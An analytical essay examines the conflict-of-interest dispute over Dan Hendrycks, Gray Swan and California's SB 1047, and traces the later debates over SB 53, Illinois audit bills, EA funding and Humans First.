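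Suppose a company starts training a model in 2026 with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million. It has to write its protocol before training starts. Say one test in the protocol consists of 10,000 attempts to trick the model into explaining how to make a dangerous pathogen, and the company promises not to release the model if more than five succeed. The protocol has to describe the test in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it.

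In 2027 the developer finishes training and has to run the test. Its own staff could write the 10,000 attacks, or it could buy a tool that generates them and logs the results. Gray Swan's Shade was roughly this kind of tool, attacking a model automatically to find its weak points. Gray Swan's other product, Cygnet, was a language model built to resist such attacks, but a developer that has just spent $150 million on its own model has less use for another company's. The developer then adds safeguards, releases the model and sends the state its certification, which has to describe the testing and list any third parties it relied on.

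In 2028, an auditor reads the protocol, checks that the company ran the test and that no more than five attacks succeeded, and looks at whether the managers responsible for safety had any real authority. The auditor then signs a report listing any failures. If the company had skipped the test, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $15 million (10% of the computing cost), or up to $45 million (30%) for a later violation.

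So the testing tool is sold a year before the auditor arrives, to a different buyer and for a different purpose. Gorrell recognized this in his Pirate Wires rejoinder, where he wrote that a firm like PwC could audit only data that a tool like Shade had first collected, and that Hendrycks had therefore denied a claim that nobody needed to make. This is Gorrell's best argument, and Hendrycks doesn't answer it in his reply about audits.

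Hendrycks's distinction is also less clear than he made it sound. The auditor had to check compliance with the whole section of the bill, which required tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" of safety. An auditor who found that our developer had promised ten attacks instead of 10,000 could hardly avoid judging whether ten was enough. Still, Gorrell's claim that the audits would assess a model's safety and potential harms is further from the bill's text than Hendrycks's description.

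He also fairly pointed out that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", although Hendrycks had called himself just an adviser. His complaint that Hendrycks had denied only an intention or plan to sell audits is weaker, because it is hard to see what else a person can deny about the future.

How much Gray Swan stood to gain from the bill is much less certain than the article suggests. Only a handful of companies could spend $100 million on computing for one model. They were also the most able to write their own tests, and many were already testing. Hendrycks himself told Bloomberg that most companies were doing safety tests to comply with President Biden's executive order, as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* four days before Gorrell's article. The bill would still have been worth something to Gray Swan, because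 a legal duty is firmer than an order that the next president can cancel. But someone designing a law to sell testing tools would have set the threshold far below $100 million.

Gorrell's claim about power is weaker still. The bill required developers to consider guidance from the Frontier Model Division, the federal standards institute and other reputable bodies, and it left enforcement to the attorney general. It gave Gray Swan no role. As Gorrell said, a popular testing tool can become an informal standard, but that could happen without SB 1047. He also cited Gray Swan's contract with the British government, worth about £129,000, as a sign that the company might sponsor similar laws there. The contract is better evidence that governments would pay for Gray Swan's work without any such law.

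### The divestment

On July 25, six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The company took no position on SB 1047, said it was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and promised not to design its products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements.

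The words "will not" in the promise settle the quibble about intentions, but not the argument about Shade. Our developer could still have bought the tool in 2027 to run the tests in its protocol without Gray Swan breaking its word. But once Hendrycks had no shares, he had no financial reason to care whether the developer bought it. Gray Swan kept whatever advantage it got from having an adviser who knew the law well, which was another of Gorrell's worries, though other people would now get the profit.

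Alexander, who sympathizes with the AI safety movement, first wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity after "trolls" invented a conflict of interest. After readers objected, he added a footnote saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the $20 million was xAI equity Hendrycks said he had turned down. Turning down the xAI equity and giving up the Gray Swan shares are both evidence of character, but only the Gray Swan shares were relevant to Gorrell's charge. Neither Alexander nor Gray Swan gave a value for those shares, and Gray Swan didn't explain in its statement whether Hendrycks sold them, returned them or gave them away.

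The xAI refusal fits a pattern that began before the article. TIME had reported that Hendrycks took a salary of $1 a year from xAI and held no equity there, to avoid conflicts of interest. That makes it harder to believe he went into lobbying for the money, but it also makes the Gray Swan stake more puzzling, because he evidently knew such holdings can look like conflicts of interest and kept this one while lobbying for the bill.

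The word "trolls" is unfair to Gorrell. Gray Swan launched publicly two weeks after Hendrycks testified on July 2, so a legislator was unlikely to know about the company unless he mentioned it. Gorrell doesn't report whether Hendrycks did. A witness who owns part of a business that the bill might help should tell the committee, even if the business is small and the witness is honest.

### Other people's money

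A conflict of interest can't make a bill bad. Our developer's 10,000 attacks would expose the same weaknesses whether or not Hendrycks owned shares in the company that sold the tool. The conflict matters where people have to take his word for something, such as how cheap compliance would be. It is also a reason to search the bill for clauses that would enrich him and serve no other purpose, though Gorrell didn't identify any.

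The bill's opponents had far more money at stake. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta and Google had both written to lawmakers warning of damage to innovation in California. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invest in companies that might have to comply. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who attacked the bill in Fortune, didn't mention in her article that she had founded a billion-dollar start-up with Andreessen Horowitz's backing. Gorrell's article also didn't mention that his publisher worked for a venture firm.

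By the same standard, several of their claims fail when checked against the bill's text. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that Y Combinator had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail merely for failing to foresee misuse, though perjury requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false. A letter from Caltech researchers treated the required level of confidence in a model's safety as virtually impossible to reach, but the bill required reasonable assurance, which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

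Other complaints had some merit. Li claimed that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI because developers can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The June amendments limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, but they didn't apply that limit to the words "a covered model", and Brookings concluded that the wording could have confused people. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings considered this a misreading, but the July text did set only a computing threshold for fine-tuning, not a dollar one. Reaching that threshold would still have cost far more than a hobbyist would spend. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million.

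Pirate Wires also made this kind of mistake. Friedman wrote that a reportable "AI safety incident" could be a model doing anything its user had not requested, whether or not it was harmful. She left out the opening of the bill's definition, which requires that the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Her explainer is otherwise a fairly careful guide to the text, and it is more useful than Gorrell's article for learning what the bill did.

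Wiener wasn't accurate either. In a letter answering the investors, which Goldman quoted, he insisted that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. Under the bill's July text, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty for the neglect alone.

### The August amendments and the veto

In August, Wiener moved the bill closer to his own description of it. According to Brookings, the attorney general could now sue only if a critical harm had happened or was imminent, a change Anthropic had requested. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, traced many of the other August amendments to Anthropic. "Reasonable care", a standard backed by centuries of case law, replaced "reasonable assurance". Legislators also removed the penalty of perjury, limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, and set a $10 million floor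 for fine-tuning.

They also abolished the Frontier Model Division. The Board of Frontier Models took over some of its work, including the thresholds and the technical guidance, so "elimination" overstated the change. An opponent writing in From the New World called it a deception, claiming that the Division had only been renamed as the board, but the July text already had a board of that name above the Division.

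One amendment went the other way, and the final text of *SB 1047* brought the first audits forward from 2028 to January 1, 2026. Gorrell could have used the earlier date to press his conflict-of-interest argument if Hendrycks had still held his shares.

According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the amended version 30 to 9 the next day. Alexander gives the votes as 49 to 15 and 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

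According to Foley & Lardner (2024), Newsom objected to the bill's choice of which models to cover. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He didn't mention Hendrycks, Gray Swan or the auditors. Alexander thought the stated reason was insincere and suspected the influence of wealthy donors such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom fight off a recall in 2021. Alexander offered no direct evidence, and even his explanation doesn't involve Gorrell's charge, which Hendrycks had largely answered by divesting two months earlier. If Newsom meant what he wrote, he wanted rules that covered more models, which would have given a company like Gray Swan more customers.

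## What became of his arguments after the veto, late 2024 to 2026

Gorrell doesn't seem to have published anything about AI regulation under his name since Newsom's veto. He may still have written about it, because Pirate Wires moved its articles behind a paywall in late 2023 and runs some without a byline. Others have continued to make his two arguments, that audit rules create a market their advocates can profit from and that EA money is behind the politics of AI safety.

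### The Grey Pill and Pirate Wires since 2024

Pirate Wires has since launched a newsletter called The Grey Pill, whose first issue is dated November 12. Its writer is unclear. The subtitle lists four items: Jensen Huang's resignation as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a "new ai-takeoff milestone" that Anthropic "claims" to have reached, Democrats' hatred of AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who "hypes up the future". "Takeoff" is the point when AI begins to speed up its own development.

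The Grey Pill's tone differs from The White Pill's. In late 2023, Gorrell promised readers of The White Pill's 33rd issue, *Reject Doomerism!!*, new materials, better qubits, laser bone saws and other "fun stuff". The Grey Pill opens with a scandal and party politics, which The White Pill was created to keep out, and its verbs for Anthropic suggest that the writer doesn't quite believe the company. Doubting Anthropic isn't the same as worrying about AI, and a single subtitle can't show whether the new newsletter has moved from Solana's 2023 position.

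Most of the AI articles in Pirate Wires' *Year in Wires, 2025* are about topics other than catastrophe. One praises a man who corrects "ai water doomerism", meaning exaggerated claims about how much water AI uses. Two others describe tests in which language models rated the lives of some groups as more valuable than those of others, a problem similar to Gemini's.

The clearest case of someone building on Gorrell's article appeared in his own publication, Pirate Wires, before the veto. In August 2024, Dean W. Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* referred readers to the publication's earlier reporting on Hendrycks and repeated the claim that CAIS had drafted the bill "in all but name". Ball extended the profit argument from shares to jobs, saying that people who help write a law are well placed to become its gatekeepers. Divestment would not remove that advantage,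 but almost anyone with enough expertise to advise on a bill would also have it.

Ball also had a new explanation for Wiener's loyalty to the bill. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more home building, and $500,000 of it had gone to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. Ball therefore found it unsurprising that Wiener agreed with effective altruists about AI. This inference seems weak, because a senator who wants more apartments would get on with these groups whoever funded them, and a person can want apartments without having any opinion about rogue AI. Wiener gave a simpler account in an interview with Lawfare, recalling that people from AI labs and other tech workers used to come up to him in San Francisco. They were his constituents, though some may well have been effective altruists too.

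### Audits in California and Illinois

Ball expected that if SB 1047 failed, everyone would "end up right where we started". But Newsom appointed a group of academics and industry experts to advise on AI, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, based partly on their advice. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but not to hire an outside auditor.

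If the people behind SB 1047 had mainly wanted to sell compliance services, SB 53 was a poor result for them. Amendments listed in a California Assembly committee analysis weakened it further. They cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let developers keep risk assessments of internally used models private, except for confidential summaries sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A $1 million penalty is less than 1% of the computing cost of a $150 million model. Under SB 1047's July text, the penalty for a first violation could have been 10% of that cost. A company might still buy a good testing tool to protect its reputation or because it fears its own model, but the fine alone wouldn't justify much expense.

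One of the sponsors had changed too. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, returned, but the Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund as the third sponsor. This doesn't rule out the same people helping with the bill, but the law California enacted had neither the compulsory audits nor the sponsor that Gorrell had objected to.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Wiener's office made a similar point in a California Senate press release, saying that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily committed to testing their models and that the bill turned those commitments into law. That leaves a fairly small new market, since the only extra customers would be companies that had never made such commitments or would otherwise have broken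 them.

Illinois is a better test because its bill does include audits. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, SB 315 closely follows SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but also requires third parties to check whether a company is complying with its own safety framework. This is the PwC sort of audit that Hendrycks described in 2024. The RAISE Act originally required one too, but legislators removed the requirement because industry opposed it. The Secure AI Project had supported the Illinois bill since it was introduced under another number in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill in mid-May, when it was before the state Senate.

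The two companies would pay for the audits, so their support counts against the view that the requirement is a scheme to sell them something. They may have had selfish reasons for supporting it. They could show a clean audit to customers and courts, and the cost would be negligible for a company of Anthropic's size, which was reportedly raising money that month at a valuation of $900 billion. But in that case the AI companies would be the beneficiaries, which isn't what Gorrell alleged.

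It is unclear whether Gray Swan, or any other firm with ties to the people who drafted these bills, has gained from them. Higher sales at Gray Swan wouldn't settle the question, because AI companies were buying security tests before either bill existed. Someone would have to show that a customer bought a test because of the law. Hendrycks also gave up his stake in the company in 2024.

Gorrell didn't raise the worry that an auditor that a developer chooses and pays may be too lenient, because it wants to keep the client. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related argument about nonprofits. EA made AI safety a priority, which drew its members into companies such as Anthropic. Those companies became enormously valuable, and their staff now give some of their wealth to EA organizations, including ones that evaluate the companies. The post traces money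 and personal ties much as Gorrell did, but it argues that developers' money may make safety advocates too gentle, whereas he feared that the advocates would use the law to gain power over developers.

Another bill in the Illinois legislature, SB 3444, fits Gorrell's description of a conflict of interest better than SB 1047 did. It would have shielded AI companies from liability if they met some basic transparency requirements, and its sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI testified in favor of it in April. In May the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer disavowed the shield, saying that OpenAI had backed the bill for its other contents and had been "silent" on that provision. That may be true, but people could reasonably assume that a company testifying for the bill wanted the protection. SB 3444 itself provided the benefit to OpenAI, while Gray Swan could benefit from SB 1047 only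 if developers chose to buy its product.

### Sacks and the billion dollars

The argument about EA money, the second part of Gorrell's case, reached the White House. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that public distrust of AI was the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. Roytburg doesn't mention Gorrell, and there is no sign that Sacks got the idea from him.

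According to Weiss-Blatt, a small circle of donors has spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The donors are Moskovitz, whose Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest; the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Bankman-Fried. Her map includes university labs and blogs as well as campaign groups. Sacks called the funding "propaganda money", but even if the total is correct, it doesn't support that description. A grant to a laboratory that studies why models misbehave isn't propaganda in any ordinary sense, and Roytburg doesn't separate spending on research from spending on advocacy.

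Sacks's evidence that the money had worked was polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many other ways, including what newspapers may print and how people's incomes have changed in their lifetimes, that comparing them can't isolate the effect of the grants. A fairer comparison would be with other rich democracies where these donors have spent little. If people there were as pessimistic about AI as Americans are, Sacks would need another explanation.

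Open Philanthropy answered that technology had "drastically improved human well-being", that AI also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of science-fiction scaremongering, but it doesn't address how much of the money went to persuading people, the part of Sacks's charge that the organization was best placed to answer.

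Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, had a better reply. He told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction that the billionaires talk about. If donors had spent a billion dollars on brainwashing the public, it apparently hadn't worked. He added that rich people's belief in a risk is no argument against the risk. The same objection applies to Gorrell's use of Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS.

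Sacks's charge is much broader than Gorrell's because it concerns the effect of hundreds of groups on a whole country's opinions. Gorrell named one man, one company and one bill, and anyone could check whether Hendrycks owned the shares. Sacks was a venture capitalist with his own firm, Craft Ventures, so he was not a disinterested judge of who was paying whom.

### Humans First

Adelstein's point doesn't rule out a subtler version of the charge, that donors steer people's existing fears toward the laws the donors prefer. Critics accused a group called Humans First of roughly this in 2026.

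According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Humans First grew out of a project that CAIS had set up. In March it held a meeting for people on the left and the right in a New York church hall. A month later it became a conservative group under Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party activist who had helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. On May 18 it published a letter in which more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, asked the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release, a step that SB 1047 had never required.

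The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* ("astroturf" means a fake grassroots movement) argues against Humans First at length and with great hostility. It reports that two CAIS employees, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group without advertising where they worked, and that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Open Philanthropy. It also claims that staff of EA-aligned organizations made up nearly all of the group's early Instagram account.

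Kremer replied that Humans First had separated from CAIS before she joined, that it had taken no money from Moskovitz, and that he hadn't given to CAIS for several years. The last claim is a little doubtful. In July 2024, Gorrell had put Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS at around $10 million. If both totals are complete, CAIS received about $2 million after that, less than two years before Kremer spoke. But the two writers may have counted different grants, and Humans First may not have spent any of the money CAIS received.

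The founders should have been open about their employer, and conservatives who feel misled have a fair complaint. But The Dossier undermines its own headline when it turns to Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who had both signed an earlier declaration on AI. It allows that their skepticism may be genuine and concludes that the organizers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." A movement of people who already held its views isn't fake in the way the word "astroturf" suggests. Kremer's own reasons were stories of children manipulated by chatbots and of adults whom AI had helped to commit crimes or take their own lives. CAIS staff quite possibly saw that anger as useful for getting rules about catastrophic risk. Most political coalitions work like this, and Kremer can presumably judge a letter for herself before signing it on her group's behalf.

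The Dossier goes further than Gorrell by calling Humans First a "censorship vehicle", but it doesn't quote any proposal from the group to restrict what a chatbot may say. The accusation confuses two meanings of "safety", as happened in the Gemini affair. It is also harder to escape than Gorrell's was, because Kremer can't change who founded her organization, whereas Hendrycks could give up his shares.

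During the same dispute, the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, calculated that the EA movement had spent $5.9 billion in six years. That total includes spending on left-of-center political causes and nonprofit grantmaking in general, so it isn't comparable to Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion estimate of spending on AI.

### Industry money and public opinion

The AI industry and its investors were spending heavily too. Transformer cited a *New York Times* analysis from May 2026 that made Andreessen Horowitz the biggest donor in that year's midterm elections, with $115.5 million in contributions. Google and Meta had started a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, to work on California alone, as Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* reported. Weiss-Blatt's total for the EA donors is more than eight times Andreessen Horowitz's, but it built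 up over years and paid for a good deal of research, whereas the firm's money went into one set of elections. (Some of it may have had more to do with cryptocurrency, in which the firm also invests.)

The two sides didn't always spend against each other. Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, gave $500,000 to a super PAC backed by Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, which had fought SB 1047. The super PAC was opposing Saikat Chakrabarti, who was running for Congress against Wiener, so the donation helped the man who wrote SB 1047 in his 2026 race.

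The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* attributes Washington's inaction to heavy tech spending in the capital, much as Sacks attributes the public's distrust to EA money. The effect of industry money is better documented, since companies' opposition got the audits removed from New York's bill. Lobbyists can win such changes even when voters disagree, because few voters follow amendments.

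Voters apparently did disagree. Two polls in May 2026 found overwhelming support for mandatory safety testing of AI. The results don't show that people would vote on the issue, since it is easy to tell a pollster that one favors testing, and most respondents had probably never thought about who would pay for it. But they do make it less likely that a few foundations invented the demand. The behavior of the Trump administration, which owed EA donors nothing, also makes this less likely. That spring it was considering some form of government vetting of AI models before release, after Anthropic's model Mythos had alarmed officials with its ability to find security holes in software. The executive order that followed in June called for a voluntary framework.

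EA money probably matters more to the content of the rules. Without it, fewer people in Sacramento and Springfield would have had a draft about catastrophic risk ready, and legislators might have started with jobs, children or electricity. A Gallup survey that May found that 70% of Americans opposed having data centers in their own communities, a local grievance that doesn't depend on believing AI could cause human extinction.
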